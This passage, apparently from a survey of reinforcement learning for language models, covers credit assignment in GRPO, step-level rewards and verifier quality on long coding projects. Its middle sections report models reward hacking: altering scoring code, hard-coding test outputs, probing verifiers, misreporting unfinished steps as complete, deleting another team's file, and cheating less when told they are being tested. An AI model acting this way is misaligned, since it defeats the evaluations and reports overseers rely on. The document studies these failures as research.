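Agents that use tools show how failed attempts can outweigh successes even when every group contains both. Such an agent works in turns. In each turn the model writes some reasoning and then either calls a tool, for instance to run Python code, or gives its answer. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO that counts an attempt's score once per turn when it calculates the group's average and standard deviation. For groups with both successes and failures, the paper proves that the advantages of all the tokens in tool calls add up to

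$$M\,\sigma\,(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-}).$$

M is the total number of turns, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m̄⁺ and m̄⁻ are the average numbers of tool tokens per turn in correct and failed attempts. The total is negative whenever failed attempts average more tool tokens per turn than correct ones, even if most attempts succeed.

Suppose two correct attempts each have two turns of 20 tool tokens, and two failed attempts each have four turns of 30.

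1. Correct attempts account for 4 of the 12 turns, so the average score is 0.333 and the standard deviation is 0.471.
2. Tokens in correct attempts get an advantage of (1 − 0.333)/0.471 = +1.41. Tokens in failed attempts get −0.333/0.471 = −0.71.
3. The correct attempts contain 80 tool tokens and the failed ones 240.
4. The total is 80 × 1.414 − 240 × 0.707, or about −56.6. The formula gives the same result: 12 × 0.471 × (20 − 30).

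The total advantage for tool calls is therefore negative, so training discourages them. A call in a failed attempt gets −0.71 even if its code ran correctly and the model made its mistake two turns later. Counting scores by turn reduces the problem in this example. If GRPO counted each attempt once, the advantages would be +1 and −1, and the total would be −160.

With the same attempts and advantages, the average tool credit can be positive or negative depending on how the update averages over tokens. Suppose every turn contains 100 tokens. *DAPO* weights all 1,200 tokens equally, so the average is −56.6/1,200, or −0.047. The original GRPO averages within each attempt first. Tool calls make up 20 percent of each correct attempt and 30 percent of each failed one, so the average becomes (0.2 × 1.41 − 0.3 × 0.71)/2, or +0.035.

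The same reversal appeared in a real training run, in which Qwen2.5-3B learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. Tool credit was negative in 80.8 percent of the 500 batches when every token counted equally. It was negative in only 8.2 percent of the same batches when recalculated with every attempt counting equally.

The run's accuracy on validation problems peaked at 38.95 percent at step 200 and fell to 26.64 percent by step 500, well below the 35 percent of a comparison model that didn't use tools. The share of tool calls that ran without an error averaged 69.41 percent up to step 200 and 48.41 percent afterwards. Failed attempts grew from an average of 1.1 tool calls to 2.0, while successful ones stayed at about 1.1 to 1.2. The increase came partly from retries. By the end, the model called a tool again 89.4 percent of the time after a failed first call, but only 11.9 percent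 of the time after a successful one. If the attempt still ended in a wrong answer, every retry added more tokens with a negative advantage.

Negative tool credit may not have caused the decline. The model used tools in 68 percent of attempts before step 200 and 72 percent afterwards, which would be surprising if training was discouraging tool calls. The code inside the calls got worse. The detailed analysis also covers only one run. In the paper's main comparison, which used different training problems, a 3B model trained with tools in the ordinary way averaged 39.9 percent over six tests, compared with 36.4 percent for one trained without them.

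The researchers tested each part of their proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), separately, which provides better evidence about the cause. When the average advantage of the tool tokens in a group is negative, the first part raises all of their advantages by the same amount to bring the average to zero. In the worked example it would add 0.18, so calls in failed attempts would get −0.53 and calls in correct ones +1.59. The second part compares the scores of attempts at the same problem with and without a tool, and encourages whichever choice did better. The third part stores tool calls from correct attempts and trains the model to reproduce them.

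| Model and task | Ordinary training | With TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, online shopping | 56.8% | 67.2% |

In the smallest Qwen model, removing any one of the three parts lowered the mathematics average by about 3 points. Correcting the total credit therefore seems to help, although the researchers didn't measure how much results vary between repeated runs. TACA still gives good and bad calls in the same failed attempt the same credit, which would be −0.53 in the example.

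### When it helps to penalise failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model trained only on its failures improved, which suggests that penalties don't mostly destroy good steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems in several ways. One version was trained only to make successful attempts more likely, and another only to make failed attempts less likely. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one try and in at least one of 256 tries.

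| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

The model that learned only from failures nearly matched GRPO with one try per problem and did better with 256. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is a single problem. Learning only from successes made the model's answers less varied, and it could no longer solve some problems that it could previously solve with enough tries. This version of training on failures gives every failure a score of −1 with no baseline, so groups with no successes still affect the policy, unlike in GRPO.

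Zhu and colleagues explain the result by looking at individual tokens. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. When the policy gradient penalises a token with probability π, it lowers that token's logit in proportion to 1 − π and raises the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. If "20" has a probability of 99 percent, the penalty barely lowers its logit. When a failed attempt contains a less certain token, most of the probability that token loses goes to alternatives that were already likely.

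This protects sound steps that the model already takes almost every time. It doesn't protect a sound step that the model takes one time in five, which gets a push 80 times as strong as the "20" does. The correct steps most at risk are therefore those that the model has only begun to learn. (The simplified objective in Zhu and colleagues' derivation has an extra factor of π, which would shield very rare tokens too, but GRPO's update has no such factor.)

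### When penalties spread to correct answers

Penalizing a failed attempt can also make correct attempts less likely, because all attempts share the same weights. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of a correct response sometimes falls or barely rises after GRPO training, and named this *lazy likelihood displacement*. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) proves that the effect becomes stronger when the model assigned low probability to the failed responses, and when its internal representations of failed and correct responses are very similar. The representations are probably very similar when a failed response is correct until its last few lines.

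When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent with ordinary GRPO, it collapsed at step 58 of 205. Its output turned into garbled letters and symbols, and later into endless repetition. Negative advantages had outweighed positive ones for almost the whole run. The researchers suspect that training kept pushing the model away from well-formed text that happened to end in a wrong answer, with too few successes to offset this.

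The researchers penalized a search less when more of its documents had also come up in successful attempts, and not at all when all of them had. They increased the rewards for correct final answers until these balanced the penalties for wrong ones. They also stopped training the model on a fixed marker that opens every turn, because it was rewarded in successful attempts and penalized in failed ones. With these changes, the agent no longer collapsed, and its average score over seven question-answering tests rose from 49.2 to 56.7. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Part of this gain comes from longer training, because the researchers tested the ordinary model as it was just before it collapsed.

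Knowing which searches were good accounted for only a small part of the improvement. A version that halved the penalty on every search, good or bad, scored 55.1. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* proposes another remedy, which prevents training from lowering the probability of responses that didn't earn a penalty. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this remedy also avoided the collapse and scored 54.7.

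Zhu and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem when their model began to get worse after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone. Adding the successes back at a tenth of their normal weight avoided this and gave the best overall results. The model solved 76.6 percent of MATH problems in one try and 96.7 percent within 256 tries. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also treats learning from successes and learning from failures separately, and proposes adjusting advantages by kind of attempt and by token.

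The two groups disagree about how much weight successes should get. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, Wu and colleagues got the best results when rewards and penalties for the final answer balanced exactly. Less weight on successes led to collapse, and more weight limited exploration. Zhu and colleagues did best with a much lower weight on successes. The results may differ because the tasks do. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote each solution in one go and could already solve most of the MATH test problems before training, while a search agent works over several turns and reads documents it didn't write. Neither group tried the other's task, so a developer can't assume that a balance that works for mathematics will also be safe for an agent.

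## How well scores track the goal on long projects

Most of the training experiments so far used tasks that a model can finish in minutes, such as mathematics problems, short programs and searches. AI agents now also take on projects that would take an engineer weeks, such as writing a compiler or moving an old application to new software. To train on such projects with one final score, developers need a score that covers far more behaviour than a right answer or a few tests do.

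### Why long tasks are harder to score

The number of possible interactions between a program's parts grows faster than the number of parts. A program with 20 features needs 20 tests to try each feature once, but it has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three. Any of these combinations can fail even if every feature works alone. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that testing takes up more than half of industrial software budgets.

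Long projects also have more requirements that nobody writes down. A person who asks for a compiler may not think to mention that it should reject invalid programs. A verifier may fail to check this, or may check something else the instructions left out. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, point out that such mismatches compound, because every step of a project adds requirements. Human reviewers of a sample of SWE-bench tasks flagged 38.3 percent for unclear descriptions and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. Even if each step had a 5 percent chance of a mismatch, an eight-step project would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one.

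An agent that sees every test can write code that fits only those tests, but hiding the tests solves only part of the problem. Desai and colleagues gave agents some visible tests on most tasks. They argue that without any visible tests, the instructions might have to be unnaturally specific, because the agent would lack the feedback engineers normally work with.

A longer task gives an agent more time to find a flaw in the scoring, and training would reward exploiting that flaw more strongly because honest work rarely succeeds. On SWE-Marathon's projects, every agent succeeded in less than 30 percent of its attempts.

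### Features that work alone but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of a finished program. Its 30 programming tasks range from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

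The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. In about 2,000 runs with several coding agents, nearly all the visible pass rates were close to perfect. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000.

The paper's best-known result is that the gap grows by 27 or 28 points (its text and abstract differ slightly) for every tenfold increase in code size. This slope describes the worst tenth of runs. The average gap also grew, but the paper gives no slope for it. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks had awkward interactions and some large ones divided into separate parts, so a project's size is a poor guide to how misleading its test results will be.

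The gap also mixes cheating with ordinary failure. These four programs show how much it can hide:

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that only stored expected outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database whose features didn't share information | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

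In the first program, the agent clearly cheated. It had worked out the right outputs for the visible tests and saved them, so the "compiler" couldn't compile anything else. The search program managing the agent then chose it over the genuine compiler because it had a higher visible score. The database has a different problem. Its agent wrote separate code for each feature without building the shared structure the features needed to work together, which is a common fault in hurried human work too. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Isolated features and unhandled unusual cases were much more common.

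Poor software can also have a small gap. The genuine compiler had the smallest gap in the table but failed more than half of the hidden tests, and a program that fails every test has no gap.

Models that ranked higher on a general knowledge test tended to have smaller gaps. Their visible scores were about the same as weaker models', but they passed more hidden tests. This makes sense if most of the gap comes from poor integration, since a more able model is better at designing a whole system. But even Claude Code, an agent running on the strong model Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with each of three search methods.

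The human-supervised compiler shows how a gap can arise even without cheating and with a large test suite. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines, and the compiler passed all of the more than 900 programs in a well-known set of compiler tests. All of those programs were valid, so nothing had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. On SpecBench it handled over 97 percent of valid programs correctly but failed at least 43 of the 61 tests with invalid programs. Its hidden score also overstated how well it did on new tests, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the set used during its development. If it passed all of those, it passed only about two-thirds of the rest.

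Showing agents more tests had mixed results. When the researchers added combinations of features to the visible tests, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. On several other tasks it changed little. The database result is imprecise because the task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points. A gap can also shrink without any improvement in the software, because harder visible tests lower the visible score.

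More time didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. The worst gaps persisted throughout the search and often grew. In an earlier study, which the paper includes as an appendix, the same team asked agents to speed up routines for graphics processors. The visible score measured one routine by itself, and the hidden score measured the training of a whole model that used it. Between the 10th and 100th step, the difference between the two success rates grew from 26.4 to 57.8 points. The researchers counted every routine that improved only the visible score as reward hacking, but some may have been real improvements to a part that took little of the total running time.

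### Shortcuts that earned nothing

Much more work went into SWE-Marathon's verifier. The 20 projects include rewriting Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language, and building a copy of the chat application Slack. SWE-Marathon estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. The agents had 2 to 10 hours, and an average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, mostly text that the model had to reread at every call.

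Depending on the project, the hidden checks include thousands of tests, comparisons with an existing program, speed requirements and an AI judge that operates the finished application. If a project has both tests and a judge, the final score is the lower of the two, so an attractive interface can't make up for broken functions. Before accepting a task, the designers had an AI agent try to cheat on it and fixed any weakness it found.

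Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 attempts. They then examined the log of each attempt for signs of cheating, with help from an AI judge. In 13.8 percent of attempts, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as probing the verifier. In 10.2 percent, or 132 attempts, it submitted work that contained a clear bypass, but none of these earned any reward.

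This is good evidence that careful verifiers can stop the kinds of shortcut that agents now try on long projects. If the 132 attempts were independent, the true success rate for such bypasses would be below about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the audit could find only shortcuts that left traces in the log or triggered an alarm, and nobody measured how many it missed. It might have missed a bypass subtle enough to get past the verifier.

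Blocking cheats doesn't guarantee that passing work is correct. In Yao and colleagues' audit, more than half of the passing attempts on SWE-Marathon violated a requirement. The verifier may have blocked every deliberate bypass and still accepted a lot of incomplete work, which is more common than deliberate bypasses in SpecBench.

Training with verifiers like these would not necessarily stop a model from cheating, either. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail. If honest work succeeds one time in ten, about 43 percent of groups of eight will contain no successes, and any bypasses in those groups will go unpenalized.

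### Stopping when the visible tests pass

An agent can also pass its own checks without gaming them and still be wrong. Zeng and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 69 projects. Each project is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as upgrading a program from one language version to the next, and each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. A hidden verifier checks every step.

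Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8 percent of the steps but completing only 18.5 percent of its attempts at whole projects. If each attempt had earned a single pass-or-fail score at the end, more than four-fifths of them would have scored 0, and the sound steps in them would have received no credit. Early mistakes also hurt later steps. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2 percent of the steps that followed a pass but only 14.1 percent of those that followed a failure.

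Few of these failures came from lack of time, since only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem. The hidden verifier failed 57 percent of all steps with such a report, compared with 65 percent of steps overall, so an agent's claim to have finished was only weak evidence that it had. These reports were more informative when they came from Claude Opus 5.5, because the verifier failed only 26 percent of those steps, compared with 43 percent of all the model's steps.

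Agents typically stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed. In one web-page layout task, only 2 of the visible tests covered a feature called floats, but 22 of the hidden tests did. The agent passed every visible test and got the sizes of floats wrong. An agent's own tests don't help much here, because they contain the same misunderstanding as the code. In successful attempts, agents more often compared their work with something independent, such as the original application or an official test suite.

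### What evaluators have seen frontier models do

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports earlier tests by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR ran OpenAI's o3 on two collections of software and AI research tasks, and found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of attempts on HCAST and about 30 percent on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every attempt. The model altered scoring code, for example, or retrieved an answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

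On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program. METR thinks this may have made cheating easier and brought it to the model's attention. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they used different agent software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of letting the model see the scoring code.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this behaviour. METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" every time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR table showing that, on one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of attempts, both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat." When the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95 percent. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the difference between 80 and 95 percent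 is three attempts.

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost useless. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
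| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't treat any of these as a robust measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. A training run that used these tasks without a separate check for cheating would have scored the attempts as in the last row.

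The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated system within stated limits. Every model examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to go outside those limits, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less, which AISI takes to suggest that training details matter a great deal. Models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

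Other comparisons of ability and cheating disagree. Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a report by the coding company Cursor and a benchmark called ImpossibleBench both found more cheating in more capable models. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT models in Cursor's results and Anthropic's Claude models in ImpossibleBench's. SpecBench found smaller gaps in more capable models. Some of this disagreement is probably due to counting different things, since a more capable model may be better both at integrating software properly and at finding flaws in a grader.

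### Models released in autumn 2026

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic appear to cheat much less than rival models on tests designed to tempt them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes results that the AI safety company Gray Swan published in December. In 25 scenarios, each run repeatedly, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8 percent, the lowest of any model tested, compared with 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios also cover behavior other than trying to fool a grader. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

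OpenAI reported a similar change on a test it built to measure whether a model goes beyond its assigned task when that task is very hard or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the rate of going beyond the task was 48.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's safeguards, and 0.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

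Tentative results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), from a benchmark still in development, suggest why that caution matters. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts on average, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next-lowest model. On one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

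The researcher tried only one such sentence on one task, but the result raises the possibility that some of the improvement depends on a model recognising a test. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating also looked at first like a mistake by the graders, because the model's descriptions of its solutions gave different numbers from its code. METR had warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that far fewer faults in future models could mean the models had learned to avoid detection. The low rates are still encouraging, but they come mostly from short, constructed scenarios and don't show how closely a final score would track the quality of a project that takes weeks.

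### From behaviour to its cause

All of these evaluations test models after training. The models receive no reward from the tests, as METR points out in its report on o3, so any link to training is an inference. METR's inference is reasonable because its tasks probably resemble the ones used in reinforcement learning, where cheating would have earned reward. But developers also train models on human text, worked examples and human preferences, which could also have contributed to the cheating.

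Cheating also depends on the setting. In a subset of SWE-Marathon's failed attempts, cheating accounted for 57 percent of GPT-5.5's failures with one kind of agent software and 24 percent with another. The model was the same, so its training alone can't explain the difference. A system can also learn shortcuts without reinforcement learning, as the pneumonia program did when it learned to recognise hospitals.

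*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) got closer to the cause by examining one model at several points in its training. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, used four saved versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They wanted to measure *reward-seeking*, which they define as how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal this when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

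The researchers took an early and a late version of the model, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents. For one copy of each version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, the documents swapped the two preferences. All four copies then did a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but needed that tool to finish.

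| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested all four versions with documents about trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and European law. Preferences changed much less between versions when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents,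 though the shift toward the grader was small or uncertain on some tests.

The study also included two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests that the models could edit. The reward depended only on whether a solution passed, and both models learned to change the tests. This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. These comparisons are useful because they include each model before it learned to cheat.

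The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Even so, the study gives good reason to think that reinforcement learning can make a model attend more to its grader. It doesn't show that scoring only at the end causes this, because no comparison model received scores for its intermediate steps.

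Models can also game step scores. One learned to split its reasoning into tiny steps to collect more reward. To separate the effect of a score's timing from that of its quality, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same long projects, giving one copy a single final score and another scores along the way, with equally careful checks for both. They could then compare how often each copy cheats on projects whose hidden tests neither had seen.

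## Trials of giving credit step by step

Several groups have compared a single final score with credit given along the way, although on much shorter tasks than writing a compiler. Zhang lists 56 methods for dividing up credit, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Zhang sorts them by the size of the unit that gets credit, from a single token to a whole agent in a team, and by the source of the estimate, such as a trained scorer, sampled continuations or a review of the finished attempt. Methods that repair the credit in failed attempts, such as InT, VPPO and TACA, fit the same scheme. Zhang doesn't rank the methods, because their papers used different tasks and comparisons.

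### Trained step scorers

The most direct approach is to train a second model to mark each step. A process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far, then estimates the probability q that the latest step is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this into a reward by taking the logarithm:

$$r_t = \log q(\text{step } t \text{ is correct} \mid \text{problem, steps } 1 \text{ to } t)$$

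A step that the scorer rates as 90 percent likely to be correct gets a reward of −0.11, and a step rated at 50 percent gets −0.69. No step can get more than zero. Ten steps at 95 percent total −0.51, while a solution with only one such step gets −0.05. Unless something rewards the model for finishing, it gets the highest total reward by writing as little as possible.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, made process reward models well known. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a scorer on the labels. Out of many finished solutions to each problem, the one it scored highest was correct 78 percent of the time, a better result than that of a scorer trained only on final answers. But the researchers didn't use the scorer to train a policy. Selecting among finished solutions is a milder test,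 because the model that wrote them has had no chance to adapt to the scorer's mistakes.

### Finishing the attempt many times

VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024), assigns credit to each step without a trained scorer. At the start of each step, the policy finishes the task several times from that point, and the share of successful attempts is the point's estimated value. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it. If 3 of 8 attempts succeed from the point before a step and 6 of 8 succeed from the point after it, the step gets +0.375.

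This method relies only on the check of the final answer, so it adds no new scorer that the model could exploit. However, its estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation. With eight continuations, a value near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such values has a standard error of 0.25. Most steps in a long solution change the chance of success by much less than that. An attempt with 20 steps also needs 160 continuations, which together contain about as much text as 84 complete attempts.

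Kazemnejad and colleagues reported that VinePPO outperformed PPO on school and competition mathematics, with as few as one-ninth of the updates and as little as one-third of the training time. The method suits mathematics because feeding the model the text up to an earlier step is enough to resume from there, which is not true of many agents' tasks.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

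A designer could also simply pay a small bonus for useful-looking steps. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus is safe. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher the closer the situation is to the goal. The reward for moving from s to s′ then becomes

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

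where γ is the weight on later rewards. As Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, explain, any policy that is best under R′ is also best under R.

If γ is 1, each potential is added once and subtracted once over a whole attempt, except for the first and the last. If the potential is also zero whenever an attempt ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Every attempt starts there, so every total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In the boat race, the potential could be the distance covered along the course. A boat circling in the lagoon would gain potential on one half of each lap and lose it on the other, so circling would earn no net bonus.

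The advantages in the earlier example of two routes work in the same way, with the policy's current chance of success as the potential. But a trainer who adds up the bonuses and gives the total to every token gains nothing, because the total is the same for every attempt in the group and GRPO subtracts the group's average. The bonuses can help only if each step gets credit for just the rewards that come after it. A step taken in situation s then gets the final score minus Φ(s), so the potential acts as a baseline that changes from step to step. This reduces noise if the potential is a good one. A bad potential can make the best policy harder to find, though it doesn't change which policy is best.

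An arbitrary bonus has no such guarantee. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that made slide presentations and received a reward of 0.01 for each successful tool call. One tool, which reviewed the slides, reported success whatever state they were in, while calls to more productive tools could fail and lose the agent points. By about step 500 of training, the agent had settled on calling the review tool over and over. The average reward had risen from about −0.9 to −0.1, so the reward curve looked like progress. The paper also attributes this behavior to the lack of a KL penalty. A bonus for changes in slide quality would have been zero for these reviews, since they didn't change the slides.

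*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends giving most step bonuses only if the attempt reaches the goal. Otherwise, an agent that earns points for filling in the fields of a web form may keep filling them in and never submit it. If no attempts succeed, however, this rule cancels every bonus and leaves the agent nothing to learn from. Verma therefore always rewards valid formatting and safe behaviour, and rewards progress only when a program confirms it, for example by checking that the fields contain the right values. These bonuses are easier to design than potentials but less safe, because they can still change which successful attempt scores best.

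Verma trained a search agent on a plain sum of rewards for accuracy and for good practices, such as basing answers on the retrieved documents. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

### Tying step scores to the final answer

Ordinary process reward models judge steps one at a time, and their scores needn't add up to anything meaningful. *Linking Process to Outcome* proposes Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), in which they do. For each step, the scorer estimates h(t), the probability that this step makes the right answer unreachable, given that every earlier step was sound. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t is

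$$S(t) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t)),$$

and the reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)). Suppose h is 0.02, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1 over four steps. The rewards are −0.02, −0.02, −0.69 and −0.11. They add up to −0.84, the logarithm of 0.43, which is the estimated chance that the final answer is right. The third step gets most of the blame.

The scorer learns from solutions labeled with the first wrong step and whether the final answer was right. For a correct solution, training raises S at the last step. For a wrong one, it lowers S and raises the estimated probability that the first error occurred at the labeled step.

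Zhang and colleagues derive the rewards from the shaping formula, with log S(t) as the potential, but the formula's guarantee doesn't cover training without a verifier. That guarantee requires a real reward for reaching the goal and a potential that ends at a fixed value. CRM's potential ends at log S for the finished solution, so without a verifier the total reward is just the scorer's rating, and a policy could raise it by exploiting the scorer's errors.

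In the experiments, training with older scorers raised the reward while accuracy fell, but training with CRM was stable and worked about as well as training with a checker that knew the answers. CRM therefore looks most useful when no such checker is available. When scorers built on Qwen2.5-3B chose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, CRM's choice was right 56.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent for a standard process reward model and 49.2 percent for a scorer trained only on final answers. With scorers built on a Llama model, CRM had no advantage over the standard process reward model on GSM-Plus, a set of simpler word problems.

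*TRACE* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. After each tool call, a fixed reference model estimates the probability of the known correct answer, and the call's reward depends on how much that probability has changed. A search that finds a relevant document should therefore earn more than one that returns information the agent already had. The method combines these rewards with the ordinary GRPO advantage, so the final result still affects training.

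### Weighting tokens by their influence

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) keep GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt but divide it unevenly among the tokens, based on how much each one influences the model's final answer. The thorough version of their method, OAR-P, replaces one token at a time with a blank and calculates how far the probabilities of possible answers shift, which takes one extra pass through the model per token. OAR-G, which needs less compute, adds slight random noise to the model's internal representation of all the tokens and uses a single backward pass to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token.

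The method then turns influence into weights. The token with the least influence in its attempt gets a weight of 0, one at a chosen threshold gets 1, and the most influential gets 3. The method then rescales the weights to average 1, which keeps the attempt's total advantage the same. The table gives the average over eight measures on five mathematics tests, some with one try per problem and some with 32.

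| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Weights based on the model's uncertainty | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 |

Random weights didn't help, so the improvement probably comes from where the weight goes. The improvement is small, though, and the responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, far shorter than those of leading reasoning models.

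OAR also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Every weight is positive or zero, so a token's advantage never takes the opposite sign from the whole attempt's advantage. An influential correct step in a failed attempt gets a larger penalty than under GRPO, and an influential error in a successful attempt gets a larger reward. The false statement that "there are 2 days in a day", which led to a right answer about face masks, would probably have been among the most rewarded parts of that solution.

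### Self-diagnosis with prices from results

In Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, the model looks for its own mistakes, but the final results determine how much each kind of mistake costs. The method, called FAULT, works as follows:

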